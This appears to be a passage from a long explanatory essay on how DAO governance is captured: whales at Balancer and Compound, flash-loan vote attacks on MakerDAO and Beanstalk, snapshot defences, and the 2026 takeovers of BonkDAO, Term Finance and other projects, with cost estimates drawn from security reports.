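A vote at Aave in March 2022 looks more deliberate. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (Dotan, Yaish and colleagues, 2023) describes how an address acquired AAVE tokens and proposed that Aave accept TerraUSD, a currency meant to stay at one dollar. The address cast 230,900 of the 487,700 votes in favour and disposed of its tokens right after the vote. It had received funds from an address associated with Terraform Labs, the company behind TerraUSD. Two months later TerraUSD collapsed, and Aave's holders voted to freeze it. The other voters had raised little objection to the proposal, so part of the problem was that nobody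 else had examined it closely enough.

### Humpy at Balancer

The pseudonymous trader Humpy is the clearest example of a large token holder who used a DAO's rules for private gain. The exchange Balancer gave votes, called veBAL, to people who locked up tokens. Voters decided which trading pools would receive newly created BAL, Balancer's token, as a reward for depositors. The lock-up was supposed to give voters a long-term interest in the exchange.

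Humpy acquired 35% of all veBAL. According to The Defiant, a news site, he owned most of the deposits in a pool, voted rewards to that pool and collected them. Over six weeks in 2022, he directed $1.8 million of BAL to a pool for a little-used token, CREAM. Dotan and colleagues report that Balancer earned only about $17,000 from the pool over the same period. Other holders paid for the rewards, because each new BAL diluted the ones they owned.

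Balancer's holders voted for new safeguards and cut off the CREAM pool. Humpy moved on to another pool, and the two sides spent months making competing proposals before they negotiated. Under the agreement, published by Humpy, Aura and Balancer, in *[BIP-128] Peace Treaty*, Humpy promised to put no more than 17.5% of his votes on any one pool, to stop adding to his position and to give up about 750,000 veBAL. A group of Balancer's shareholders would give up the same amount. In return, his opponents dropped their proposals for stricter rules, and everyone promised "not to meddle in each other's affairs".

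The treaty limited Humpy, but it depended largely on him keeping his word and left him one of the most powerful voters. In 2026, danielmk, 0xDanko and colleagues, in *[BIP-919] BAL Tokenomics Revamp*, wrote that Humpy and Aura, the service that collected other people's locked votes, had "captured" veBAL governance. They proposed to stop creating BAL, send all fees to the treasury, end the benefits of locking and let a core team make day-to-day decisions while holders kept a vote on major matters.

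A participant who was preparing a parallel plan for Aura denied that it had acted against Balancer. The founder of Tetu, a project whose Balancer tokens were permanently locked, called the plan "economically equivalent to a rug pull", meaning that insiders were abandoning a project at investors' expense. Another critic pointed out that the team would also decide which matters counted as major.

danielmk and colleagues won the vote in April 2026 by 54.5% to 45.5%. Stake DAO's *[BIP-921] 1-BAL-1-Vote Reconfiguration* then gave each BAL one vote without a lock-up. Balancer's members had got rid of the system that Humpy exploited, but they did it by giving much of their own power to managers. Balancer is also an awkward case for the view that lock-ups align a whale with everyone else. Humpy had to lock up his tokens, and the rewards he collected in the meantime made it worthwhile.

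### Humpy at Compound

In July 2024 the Golden Boys, a group led by Humpy, put forward Proposal 289 at Compound to place 499,000 COMP from the treasury in an investment scheme that the group controlled, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. Opponents alleged that the group had bought large numbers of tokens on the open market to get the proposal through. It passed on 28 July with 51.84% of the votes, according to Haig's *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*.

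The sum was about 5% of all COMP in existence and more than the 400,000 votes Compound required for a quorum. Unchained's *Compound Governance Attackers Agree to Cancel Proposal in Exchange for Staking Product* reports that, by some estimates, the transfer would have given Humpy enough COMP to influence future votes. Mara's first vote in the invented DAO was likewise meant to make the next one easier to win.

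Humpy's opponents had lost the vote, so they turned to the people who held special keys. Humpy cancelled Proposal 289 after they gave him until the end of 29 July to do so. If he had refused, according to The Defiant's *Compound Agrees to Distribute 30% of Reserves to COMP Stakers*, the Compound team's multisig would have installed a new voting contract that took away the voting power of the delegate behind the proposal.

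The large holder got something in return for backing down. CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024) reports that the two sides agreed on a plan to pay 30% of Compound's reserves each year to people who staked COMP, in proportion to their stakes. The DAO would control the scheme, and every holder could join. But a lending service keeps such reserves partly to cover bad loans. Blockworks reports that the deal also cancelled a proposed two-day delay on payments from the treasury.

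Proposal 289 comes close to the definition of capture because it would have moved the members' assets to one group's scheme against the wishes of almost half the voters. Humpy's supporters could answer that the tokens were idle and the scheme offered a return. The voting rules did not stop Humpy, who withdrew because a few key holders were ready to override the vote.

### Voting on facts at Polymarket

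Polymarket sends disputed bets to UMA, whose token holders vote on what happened, so a large holder can do harm without touching a treasury. In March 2025, people had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. UMA's voters answered yes, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. One large holder reportedly cast about five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its users' expectations, but let the result stand and gave no refunds.

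It isn't clear whether the holder had also bet on the outcome, and without a bet there may have been no private gain. UMA's incentives offer another explanation. Voters on the losing side forfeit a small part of their stake, so every voter has a reason to choose the answer they expect to win, even if they think it is wrong. If they know which answer a large holder prefers, they may vote for it too. In August 2025 UMA began to let only an approved list of experienced users propose answers for Polymarket. That should reduce bad proposals and disputes, but large holders have as many votes as before when a dispute arises.

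### Founders and the firm that writes the code

Founders and developers can have a different kind of conflict with token holders, because the DAO may pay them, depend on their work or compete with their company. Kitzler and colleagues identified people who owned, administered or wrote code for 872 DAOs and measured their share of the votes. The median share was 4.3%. In 66 DAOs (7.5%), such contributors cast more than half of the votes on average, though this includes votes by people who worked on other DAOs.

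In 178 DAOs, the project's own contributors decided at least one proposal, meaning they had more voting power than the other supporters of the winning option and more than everyone who backed the runner-up. They decided 2,100 of 35,124 proposals, or 6%. Many of these may have been uncontroversial, since a proposal could count even if nobody voted against the contributors. But Kitzler and colleagues could not identify every developer, so the true numbers are probably higher.

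A dispute at Aave raised the question of what holders can do when they disagree with the founding firm. Aave's DAO controls the lending contracts, while the founding firm, Aave Labs, ran the main website and held the brand. In December 2025, delegates complained that Aave Labs had changed the website's token-swapping feature so that its fees went to the company instead of the DAO's treasury. The company replied that the website was its own product, which it had paid to build.

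Ernesto Boado, a former technical head of the company, drafted a proposal to give the DAO control of the web addresses, social media accounts and trademarks. Aave Labs put it to a vote just before Christmas, and Boado objected that he had not agreed to this. About 55% of the votes were against, 41% were abstentions and 3.5% were in favour. Shortly before the vote, Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, had bought AAVE worth about $10 million. Critics accused him of buying influence, and he said he had not used those tokens to vote.

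Many of the holders who abstained or voted against the proposal objected to the rushed process, so the result doesn't show that holders were content with the company's position. Because the proposal failed, it also doesn't show whether a vote could have bound the company. If it had passed, the holders would have needed the company's cooperation or a court to transfer a trademark, because no smart contract could have done so.

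The holders could use the treasury as a bargaining tool. In February 2026 Aave Labs offered to send all revenue from its Aave-branded products to the DAO in return for a large grant of money and tokens. The holders could refuse to pay a firm whose conduct they disliked, but they had no code that could make it hand over its website.

### When large holders lose

In ordinary companies, large shareholders often protect small ones because they have enough at stake to monitor the managers. Han and colleagues leave this benefit out of their model, which assumes that a DAO has no managers to monitor. But real DAOs often do have a firm that needs monitoring, as Aave does, and someone with a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens is unlikely to spend weeks studying that firm's fees. Large holders can also oppose one another. Humpy won the vote at Compound by less than four percentage points, and small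 holders alone could hardly have made it that close.

Uniswap is the best example of a large investor losing a vote. Cong and colleagues write that a16z holds enough tokens there to sway votes single-handedly. In early 2023, Uniswap's holders voted on whether to open the exchange on BNB Chain, a blockchain associated with Binance, and send governance instructions there through a service called Wormhole. a16z had invested in a competing service, LayerZero, and cast 15 million votes against the plan. The plan passed in February with about two-thirds of the votes.

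This is close to the best kind of evidence for constraint, because a powerful holder with a commercial interest in the result tried to get its way and lost under the ordinary voting rules. But a16z had already weakened its own position by giving so many of its votes to independent delegates, some of whom voted for the plan. Uniswap's rules did not require a16z to do this, and another investor could have kept all its votes.

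## How can someone win a vote with tokens borrowed for a few seconds?

A whale that harms its own DAO usually bears part of the loss, because its tokens fall in value along with everyone else's. Someone who borrows tokens, votes with them and returns them avoids that loss. On Ethereum, a flash loan lets a borrower do all this within a single transaction, without collateral.

### A loan that nobody can fail to repay

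Lenders on a blockchain normally want collateral worth more than the loan, because they can't pursue an anonymous address for a debt. Flash loans need no collateral because Ethereum cancels every step of a transaction if a required condition fails. One transaction can call many contracts in turn, so the borrower writes a smart contract that takes the loan, uses the money and repays it with a fee, all in the same transaction. If the contract doesn't repay the loan by the end, the transaction fails and all balances stay as they were before the loan.

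A loan that isn't repaid is therefore cancelled as if it had never been made, and the borrower loses only the network's transaction fee. *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (2023), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, explains this arrangement and calls it nearly "risk free" for both sides. Since the lender can't suffer a default, it doesn't matter who the borrower is or how little they own. The main limit on a loan's size is the amount in the lending pool.

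Suppose Mara, from the invented DAO with 10,000 tokens and a treasury of 1,000 ether, owns no tokens on the day of the vote. The DAO counts votes by current balances and carries out a winning proposal at once. She borrows 600 tokens, votes for a proposal to send her the 1,000 ether, triggers it, and returns the tokens with a small fee. The tokens may be worthless an hour later, but she loses nothing from that because she doesn't own any.

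Token voting relies on voters having something to lose, but when votes are counted, a borrower's balance looks the same as a long-term holder's. In Han and colleagues' model, the prospect of a loss restrains a whale. Someone who borrows tokens through a flash loan doesn't face that loss and pays only a fee for the votes.

### The warning to MakerDAO

In early 2020 MakerDAO was the largest lending service on Ethereum. Users deposited ether as collateral and received DAI, a currency pegged to the dollar. Holders of MakerDAO's governance token, MKR, voted by locking their tokens in support of one of several candidate contracts. The contract with the most tokens supporting it controlled the system, including the collateral. Voting never closed, so a new contract could win at any time.

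In December 2019 the programmer Micah Zoltu warned that a malicious contract could win a vote in MakerDAO and take all the ether it held. CoinDesk's *Developer Flags Big-Money Loophole for Stealing All the ETH in MakerDAO* reports his estimate that 40,000 MKR would be enough for a sophisticated attack. Only a few large holders had that many tokens and could act quickly.

Gudgeon, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *The Decentralized Financial Crisis*, showed how a flash loan could let someone without any MKR do the same. They used the state of Ethereum on 7 February 2020. About 76,000 MKR backed the governing contract, but this often fell below 50,000 MKR (worth $27.5 million), especially while holders were moving their tokens from an old contract to a new one. MakerDAO had set its safety delay for newly elected contracts to zero.

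The attacker would first place a malicious candidate contract on the blockchain. In a second transaction, they would borrow ether, exchange it for 50,000 MKR, vote the candidate in, create new DAI, and take enough ether from the collateral to repay the loan. Gudgeon and colleagues estimated a profit of $191 million and transaction fees of about $15. The attacker could write the transaction to cancel itself if it was unprofitable.

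The lending pools were still too small for this. At the market price, 50,000 MKR would have cost about 115,000 ether, but buying that much would have pushed up the price and raised the total to about 379,000 ether. The two flash lenders that Gudgeon and colleagues considered had only 97,000 ether between them. One of them, Aave, was growing by about 5% a day and at that rate would have had enough on its own in 66 days.

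Gudgeon and colleagues told MakerDAO about the flash loan version on 18 February. Three days later, MakerDAO set the delay to 24 hours. An attacker could no longer repay the loan with the collateral, because the loan was due within the same transaction and the collateral could not be taken for another day. Holders would also have a day to vote the malicious contract out.

OpenZeppelin (2020) predicted in March that governance would be the next target for flash loans. It argued that many projects relied on a "no-whales assumption", meaning they assumed that nobody except their own creators held a very large share of the tokens.

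### The first borrowed votes

The first known use of a flash loan in a DAO vote came in October 2020, at MakerDAO. The project B.Protocol needed approval from MKR holders to use MakerDAO's price oracle. Its proposal went up on Friday 23 October and had to pass by Monday, before a monthly batch of other proposals. According to The Block's *MakerDAO issues warning after a flash loan is used*, B.Protocol's team got it through on Monday with a single transaction in which they borrowed ether, used it as collateral to borrow about $7 million of MKR, voted, and returned everything.

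The proposal was harmless and might have passed anyway. In the forum thread *[Urgent] Flash Loans and securing the Maker Protocol*, B.Protocol's founder, Yaron, wrote that the team had wanted to start a technical discussion about the weakness and regretted not reporting it more responsibly. Another participant noted that the team had arranged the loan to avoid Aave's 0.09% fee.

A more serious problem appeared the next day, 27 October. For the first time, more MKR was available for flash loans than was backing the governing contract, according to MakerDAO's *Episode 116* (2020), the record of a 29 October governance call. For a short while, anyone could have borrowed enough votes to elect a malicious contract. The safety delay, by then only 12 hours, would still have protected the collateral, but holders would have had to organize a counter-vote before it ended.

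Holders voted to extend the delay to 72 hours, so that they would have the weekend and one more day to respond to an attack on a Friday. They also removed two emergency powers that voters could use without delay, one to freeze the price oracles and one to stop forced sales of borrowers' collateral. An attacker with borrowed votes could have misused either power.

Removing these powers also took them away from honest voters. Holders had previously been able to freeze a false price during the hour before it took effect, but now they would have to wait three days to do so. Nik Kunkel, from the team that ran the oracles, said on the call that the protection did not come "for free", but he still thought borrowed votes were the greater danger.

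In December, MakerDAO's *Maker DsChief 1.2 Governance Security Update Requires MKR Holder Actions* (2020) asked holders to approve a new voting contract. Tokens locked for voting could be unlocked only in a later block, so nobody could vote with borrowed MKR and repay the flash loan in the same transaction. With that protection, holders could regain their emergency powers. But they all had to move their tokens to the new contract manually, and no governance action was possible until 80,000 MKR supported its activation.

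### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk issued a currency, the bean, meant to stay at one dollar. People who deposited beans or certain related tokens received votes. An ordinary proposal took effect only after voting had closed, so late deposits could not change the result. But an emergency route allowed a proposal to take effect as soon as it was 24 hours old and had two-thirds of all votes.

On 16 April 2022, someone deposited about 212,000 beans, enough to reach the 0.1% of votes required to make a proposal, and submitted two proposals. At a public meeting after the attack, Beanstalk's founders said that both had looked like the same donation of 250,000 beans to Ukraine. The development team had known about every earlier proposal in advance, so the founders thought the appearance of these two was "a little bit weird", but they took no action.

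One of the proposals was a cover for the other, which handed over everyone's deposits. Stephens points out in *Flash loan governance vulnerability* that the harmful proposal referred to an address that contained no code when it was submitted, so even a careful voter could not have read what it would do.

Just over 24 hours later, the attacker took out flash loans of $1 billion in three dollar-pegged currencies, along with smaller amounts of beans and a fourth such currency. According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, the attacker exchanged the money for tokens that carried votes at Beanstalk, deposited them and gained more than 78% of the votes. The proposal was old enough and had more than two-thirds of the votes, so the attacker could execute it immediately. It transferred Beanstalk's deposits to the attacker, who repaid the loans, sent $250,000 to a Ukrainian donation fund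 and left with 24,830 ether, worth about $76 million. CertiK's figures imply that borrowing the $1 billion incurred a $900,000 fee, which the attacker could pay from the stolen deposits.

Beanstalk's waiting period failed because it came before the attacker's votes. Members had a day to examine a proposal that seemed to have little support, but no time to respond after it gained a majority and before they lost their money. The attacker passed every check that the programmers had written into the contract. MakerDAO's delay ran after a vote, when holders could see what had won.

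Beanstalk's founders said that the emergency code had been there since launch and was part of the first outside audit. Gudgeon and colleagues had described a flash-loan takeover in detail in early 2020, and by the end of that year MakerDAO had publicly redesigned its voting contract to prevent one. That makes it hard to accept Stephens's argument that such takeovers were still largely undocumented when Beanstalk launched in August 2021. Beanstalk's ordinary voting route was safe from flash loans, so the designers may simply not have given the emergency route the same protection.

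### What Beanstalk lost and what the attacker gained

The Beanstalk attacker gained less than half of the $182 million that many accounts report as stolen. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement from the development team, Beanstalk Farms, reports the theft of about $77 million in assets other than beans. The $182 million figure appears in Morris's *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (2022) and Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers*, and Dotan and colleagues put the attacker's profit at over $180 million.

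The founders explained that the total value in Beanstalk before the attack included the beans, while the $77 million did not. The attacker also took some 36 million beans, but their price fell to about 20 cents after the attack, and the team later destroyed them. Stephens instead attributes the difference to loan repayments, exchange fees and unfavourable prices. Loan repayments can't explain it, because the borrowed money never belonged to Beanstalk.

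The $182 million better reflects the harm to members, whose beans lost most of their value. Someone deciding whether to attack would consider the $76 million, which was still more than 80 times the loan fee.

The team paused Beanstalk and removed on-chain voting. According to Beanstalk's documentation, members now vote on Snapshot, and a multisig carries out the results if five of its nine key holders sign, so the project again relies on people. The founders had argued that the system needed only "flash loan resistance" and that a truly autonomous project required on-chain voting.

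### What a snapshot repairs

If Beanstalk had counted votes from an earlier snapshot of balances, as Compound does, the borrowed billion dollars would have given the attacker no votes beyond those from the original small deposit.

Voters can still exploit a badly designed snapshot. Verichains' *Governance Attack* describes a voting system in which a borrower could trigger the snapshot in the same transaction as the loan. The contract then recorded the borrowed balance permanently and counted it after the tokens had been returned. Stephens adds that all votes on a proposal must use the same snapshot, or voters could count the same tokens twice by moving them between addresses. Sigma Prime's *Common Vulnerabilities* recommends checking balances over several blocks, because one operator may now control several blocks in a row and could hold tokens only when balances are checked.

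A snapshot does not stop people who can hold tokens for longer than one transaction. They can buy the tokens or borrow them through an ordinary loan with collateral. Under rules like Compound's, the time of the snapshot is public about two days in advance. A borrower needs the tokens only at that moment and can return them before voting begins, because the votes stay with the address.

Borrowing $10 million worth of tokens for one day at an interest rate of 10% a year costs about $2,700. The borrower might also have to put up $15 million in collateral, but gets it back on repayment. Snapshots therefore exclude attackers with no money of their own, but add almost no cost for an attacker who already has $15 million.

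At Compound, people could sometimes earn money by borrowing votes. Dotan and colleagues report that on two occasions its rewards for borrowers exceeded the interest on COMP loans, until holders voted to change the rewards. The researchers also found an address, funded by an index fund called DeFi Pulse Index, that held AAVE only while its own proposal was under way. The proposal made the fund's token acceptable as collateral at Aave. More than a year later, Aave's members decided that this was too risky and reversed it.

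MakerDAO's holders discussed locking voters' tokens for a day, a week or longer. One argued in the forum that borrowers would not want to risk a price change for that long. That argument applies to someone who borrows ether and buys MKR with it, but someone who borrows MKR itself owes the same number of tokens whatever the price. Another participant warned that a long lock would discourage honest voters too, and nobody knew how long would be enough.

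The supply of tokens to borrow also depends on where holders keep them. At the time, the largest pool for trading MKR on Balancer paid depositors about 17% a year in rewards, and a flash borrower could use the MKR in it. Each depositor kept the income, while all holders shared the risk of a takeover. MakerDAO's team asked people to move their tokens into the voting contract, but MakerDAO also needed MKR to be easy to trade. A forum user started a poll on whether to destroy borrowed MKR after a successful attack, which would have made careless lenders share the loss.

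### Counting how long people have held their tokens

A further proposal is to count an address's average balance over a period, instead of its balance in one block. If an address holds *b*₁, *b*₂, … tokens for *t*₁, *t*₂, … days within a period of *T* days, its votes are

(*b*₁*t*₁ + *b*₂*t*₂ + …) / *T*.

With a period of 30 days, someone who has held 100 tokens throughout has 100 votes. A borrower who holds 3,000 tokens for one day also has 100 votes, and a flash borrower has none, because the loan lasts no time. The borrower in the earlier example would have to keep the $10 million in tokens for 30 days to get their full voting weight, and would pay about $82,000 in interest. That is 30 times as much as before, but still small compared with a treasury of tens of millions of dollars.

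Averaging makes borrowed votes more expensive, but it would also make every transfer more expensive, including for people who never vote, because the token contract would have to update a running total for each address whenever tokens moved. Someone who bought 100 tokens a day before the count would have only about three votes, while someone who had held 3,000 tokens for months and sold them all a day before would still have 2,900, even though they would no longer lose anything if the DAO failed.

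### An old flaw in 2026

More than six years after Gudgeon and colleagues warned of the attack, it still worked on at least one project. Blockaid counted at least seven takeovers of blockchain projects through their own governance between 9 June and 6 August 2026. In most of the cases it describes in detail, the attackers bought their votes. But at Unicly, a service from 2021 for trading shares in collections of digital collectibles, the attacker used a flash loan to borrow votes for a single block.

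Blockaid, which sells protection against such attacks, gives no loss figure for Unicly and doesn't explain exactly how Unicly's voting contract failed. Such flaws can survive because a smart contract keeps running as written, even after better designs appear elsewhere. To fix one, members have to write a replacement, pass it under the old rules and perhaps move their tokens by hand, as MakerDAO's holders did. If most members have abandoned the project, there may be nobody left to do this, while the old contract still controls assets and anyone can read its code.

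## When is it cheaper to buy a DAO's votes than to leave its treasury alone?

A flash loan works only against a voting contract that counts balances while the loan is outstanding. The people behind the largest DAO takeovers of 2026 didn't need one, because they could buy votes cheaply on an exchange or get them by making a small deposit.

### The takeover condition

An attacker who buys votes to take a DAO's assets can expect a profit if

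*C* − *R* < *pV*,

where *C* is the cost of control, *R* is what the tokens fetch when the attacker sells them afterwards, *V* is the value at stake, and *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds. The formula leaves out transaction fees and the risk of prosecution.

Suppose Mara starts with no tokens, and the invented DAO's tokens trade at 1 ether each. Opponents will cast 350 votes and the quorum is 400, so she needs 400 tokens, which cost 400 ether. She expects the attack to halve the token's price, so she will lose 200 ether when she sells. The treasury holds 1,000 ether and she gives herself a 60% chance of getting it, so the attempt is worth 600 ether to her before that loss. Control is this cheap because turnout is low. If opponents cast 3,000 votes, she would need just over 3,000 tokens and would lose about 1,500 ether, so she would leave the treasury alone.

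A falling token price also helps her, because DAOs set quorums in tokens while a treasury may hold ether or dollars. If the token drops to 0.1 ether, her 400 votes cost 40 ether and the treasury is as large as before. Abracadabra, a project that once held over $6 billion of its users' assets, voted in October 2026 to shut down. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the proposal passed on its second attempt, after the DAO had cut its quorum from 3 billion to 300 million SPELL, its token. The new quorum was worth only about $26,000. That vote took place on Snapshot and moved no assets by itself, but such a cut would be risky for a DAO whose votes take effect automatically, because a quorum low enough for apathetic members to reach may also be low enough for an outsider to buy.

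Thin trading can help or hinder an attacker. Tokens that few people want tend to be cheap, and members who notice an attack may be unable to buy enough of them in time to outvote it. But thinly traded tokens also cost more to accumulate and sell, as in Han and colleagues' model. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, therefore counts thin trading as a protection. In 17 of the 26 DAOs the survey checked, someone could have bought enough tokens on Uniswap in March 2024 to submit a proposal, but in only two could they have bought enough to match the votes usually cast. These figures exclude company-run exchanges such as Binance, where a later attacker bought much of what they needed.

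Some attackers have tested their chance of success in advance. One targeted Synthetify, a project on the Solana blockchain whose DAO had been inactive since December 2022. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how the attacker bought more tokens than the three biggest holders had, then submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months. Nobody else voted on any of them. In October 2023 the attacker submitted a proposal containing code that withdrew the DAO's funds, and it passed without opposition.

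### BonkDAO, July 2026

BonkDAO manages a treasury for BONK, a dog-themed cryptocurrency on Solana. To pass, a proposal needed votes in favour from 1% of all BONK, and the software then carried it out immediately. QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) gives this quorum as 880 billion BONK and the amount taken from the treasury as 4,426 billion. The amount taken was therefore about five times the quorum, whatever the price of BONK.

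On 30 June, someone using an anonymous address submitted a proposal presented as a reform of BonkDAO. It contained an instruction to send the treasury's BONK to the proposer. Halborn, a security firm, calls this instruction hidden, but QuillAudits points out that anyone could have seen it from the first day. On 4 and 5 July, after voting had begun, a second address acquired 882 billion BONK, partly by borrowing. BonkDAO counted those tokens, which a snapshot of balances at the start of voting would have excluded.

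When the vote closed on 6 July, 882.4 billion BONK were in favour and 0.7 billion against. The votes against were worth less than $4,000, so nearly the whole cost of the attack came from meeting the quorum. Halborn counted six voters besides the attacker, and Unlock Blockchain reports that more than 18,000 eligible members did not vote. The transfer ran in the same transaction that closed the vote.

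QuillAudits and Halborn estimate that the attacker spent about $4.4 million on votes, and the BONK taken was worth about $20 million. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) puts the cost of the votes at $4.1 million and argues that the attacker recovered it by withdrawing the tokens from the voting contract afterwards. But the attacker still had to sell those tokens, or return them to lenders, after the price had dropped. Warminsky's *Attackers vote themselves $20 million in BONK cryptocurrency* reports that BONK was down about 7% that afternoon.

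The illustrative table below assumes that the attacker bought every token, for $4.4 million in total, and sold them all after a single fall in price. The same fall reduces the value of the BONK from the treasury. The last column shows the probability of success the attack needed to break even.

| Fall in BONK's price | Loss on the attacker's tokens | Value of the BONK taken | Chance of success needed |
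|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $0.3 million | $18.6 million | 2% |
| 50% | $2.2 million | $10 million | 22% |
| 80% | $3.5 million | $4 million | 88% |

On these assumptions, an attacker who was sure of winning would have profited unless BONK lost more than about 82% of its value.

QuillAudits concludes that a quorum protects a treasury only if buying enough votes to meet it costs more than the treasury is worth. Even that may not be enough, because the attacker can resell the tokens. With a quorum five times as high, the votes would have cost about $22 million at the same price. If the price had then fallen 7%, the attacker would have lost $1.5 million on the tokens and gained nearly $19 million. Such a quorum would have deterred the attacker mainly because buying and selling so many tokens would have moved the price a lot.

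The attacker's true profit is uncertain. Rekt's *BonkDAO*, an anonymous account, reports that the price fell by more than 10% over the next day. Reports of the cost also differ. According to The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO*, Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that the attacker bought $8 million of BONK and borrowed more, while COIN360 includes the borrowed tokens in the $8 million. Both versions are hard to reconcile with a final stake worth little more than $4 million. Chainalysis also found that the attacker began selling $5.3 million of these tokens about an hour after the vote.

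Most of the $20 million was still a paper gain at that point. The attacker had sent only $188,000 to an exchange and moved the remaining $19 million or so to a new multisig. To sell it, the attacker would have to find buyers for nearly 5% of all BONK.

BONK's price may have held up because its treasury was worth only about 5% of the currency's $400 million market value, so buyers had other reasons to own it. The attacker held about 1% of the tokens and so bore about 1% of the damage to their price, which is far too little for the restraint in Han and colleagues' model to work.

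Not everyone agreed that this was an attack. COIN360 quotes Ogle, a pseudonymous adviser to a cryptocurrency company, who asked, "isn't this just a functioning DAO?" The voting software did work as configured, but the outcome was still capture, because one holder used the rules to take assets that belonged to all the holders.

### Other takeovers in 2026

The cheapest large takeover was at Term Finance, a lending service. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) reports that its developer, Term Labs, confirmed the attack. Customers deposited money in vaults, each with its own small DAO. Depositors had seven days to veto a change to a vault before it took effect. But they could vote only if they first converted their vault shares into a voting token, and Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover* reports that almost nobody did. Five earlier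 veto votes had attracted no votes. In the ether vault, only one account, with 0.05 shares, could vote.

In August 2026, someone gained a majority of the votes by depositing about half an ether, according to *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (Anmol, 2026). Half a share against the 0.05 held by everyone else gives 91% of the votes, which matches the figure for the ether vault in Rekt's *Term Labs*. The attacker also had every vote in five vaults for a dollar-pegged currency. Six days later, the attacker's proposal could be executed. It removed the delay on further changes, then sent the vaults' money to a contract the attacker controlled.

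Nexus Mutual says less than $30 was enough to control some of the vaults. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026), an automated summary of a news article, puts the total cost at $951, compared with roughly $1,200 for half an ether. Whatever the amount, the attacker deposited it in vaults they later emptied, so the net cost was probably close to zero. BlockSec, another security firm, warns that the risk grows as services create a separate DAO for every vault, because each DAO needs its own voters.

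At BarnBridge, an older financial service, a $600 stake gave an attacker access to money that the DAO did not hold. Years earlier, users had given BarnBridge's contracts permission to move dollar-pegged tokens out of their wallets, and many had never revoked that permission. In July 2026 the attacker locked up 32,000 of the project's tokens and passed what looked like a routine upgrade. Blockaid reports that the new code used the old permissions to take about $777,000 from some 50 wallets.

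Token of Power had only 16,384 tokens. In June an attacker bought just over half of them, then proposed, approved and executed the creation of 10 billion more in a single transaction. The attacker sold the new tokens to a trading pool on Balancer and left with 944 ether, worth $1.59 million. According to a TRM Labs analysis cited by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the attacker funded the operation with 662 ether. If the attacker spent all of that on tokens, the profit was about 282 ether, or $475,000, although BeInCrypto's *$1.58 Million Vanishes in Minutes* describes the majority as cheap.

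These cases show that a DAO's treasury can be a poor guide to the value at stake. Feichtinger and colleagues recorded no treasury for the lending service Hifi in March 2024. In October 2026, an attacker won control of Hifi's DAO with a last-minute vote, and about $1 million of collateral then moved, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026).

The table also includes a takeover attempt on the project YAM, described in Whale Alert's *YAM Finance faces governance takeover attempt* (2026), and a governance attack on the blockchain Neutron, described in White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*.

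| Target | Cost of the votes | Value taken | Rule exploited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token of Power | Up to 662 ether ($1.1 million) | $1.59 million | Tiny token supply, no delay, votes could create tokens | Attacker sold the new tokens |
| BonkDAO | $4.1–4.4 million | About $20 million | 1% quorum, no delay | About $19 million in the attacker's multisig in July |
| BarnBridge | $600 | $777,000 | Cheap votes controlled upgrades | About 50 wallets lost money |
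| Term Finance | $30 to about $1,200 | $8.5 million | Depositors had to opt in to vote | Term Labs stopped new deposits and revoked governance roles |
| YAM | 504,000 YAM | None reported; $337,000 at risk | Low quorum | Proposal still pending on 2 September |
| Neutron | $20,200 | $1.8 million of $9.5 million within reach | Cheap votes controlled applications on a chain in maintenance mode | Validators paused the chain |
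| Hifi | Not reported | About $1 million | Last-minute vote | Attacker created 25 million more governance tokens |

Some of these figures rest on a single source. The BarnBridge figures come only from Blockaid, and the Hifi figures come from EconoTimes, which relies on one blockchain researcher, Spreek. The YAM figures come from another automated news summary. Several firms have examined BonkDAO and Term Finance, but many of them sell security services and have a reason to stress the danger. BonkDAO accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the total losses from the seven takeovers Blockaid counted that summer, which it puts at about $22 million.

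At least two other attempts in 2026 failed because someone noticed them. Hypernative, which sells monitoring, describes a proposal to take over hyUSD, a token that had been dormant for more than a year. Its monitoring alerted the developers, who told other holders, and the holders outvoted the attacker within 24 hours. Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, relays Binance's report that it helped stop a proposal aimed at a $1.2 million treasury with less than 48 hours left. Successful defences attract less attention than thefts, so the known cases probably make *p* look higher than it is.

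### Earlier takeovers

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 attacks and other incidents from papers, news reports, social media and conversations with experts. They sorted the methods into four classes:

| Class | What the attacker does | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Token control | Buys, borrows or already owns enough tokens to win | 14 |
| Human-computer interaction | Misleads voters, floods them with proposals or exploits a faulty voting website | 9 |
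| Code and protocol | Exploits a bug in the DAO's contracts or a connected service | 9 |
| Bribery | Pays for votes without acquiring the tokens | 4 |

The counts add up to more than 28 because eight incidents combined several methods. BonkDAO and BarnBridge would belong to this mixed group, since their attackers bought votes and also disguised their proposals as harmless. The survey can't show how often DAOs are attacked, because nobody knows how many attempts went unreported. Feichtinger and colleagues also found that security audits look almost entirely for faults in code, so auditors could have approved BonkDAO's contracts without considering the price of 1% of BONK.

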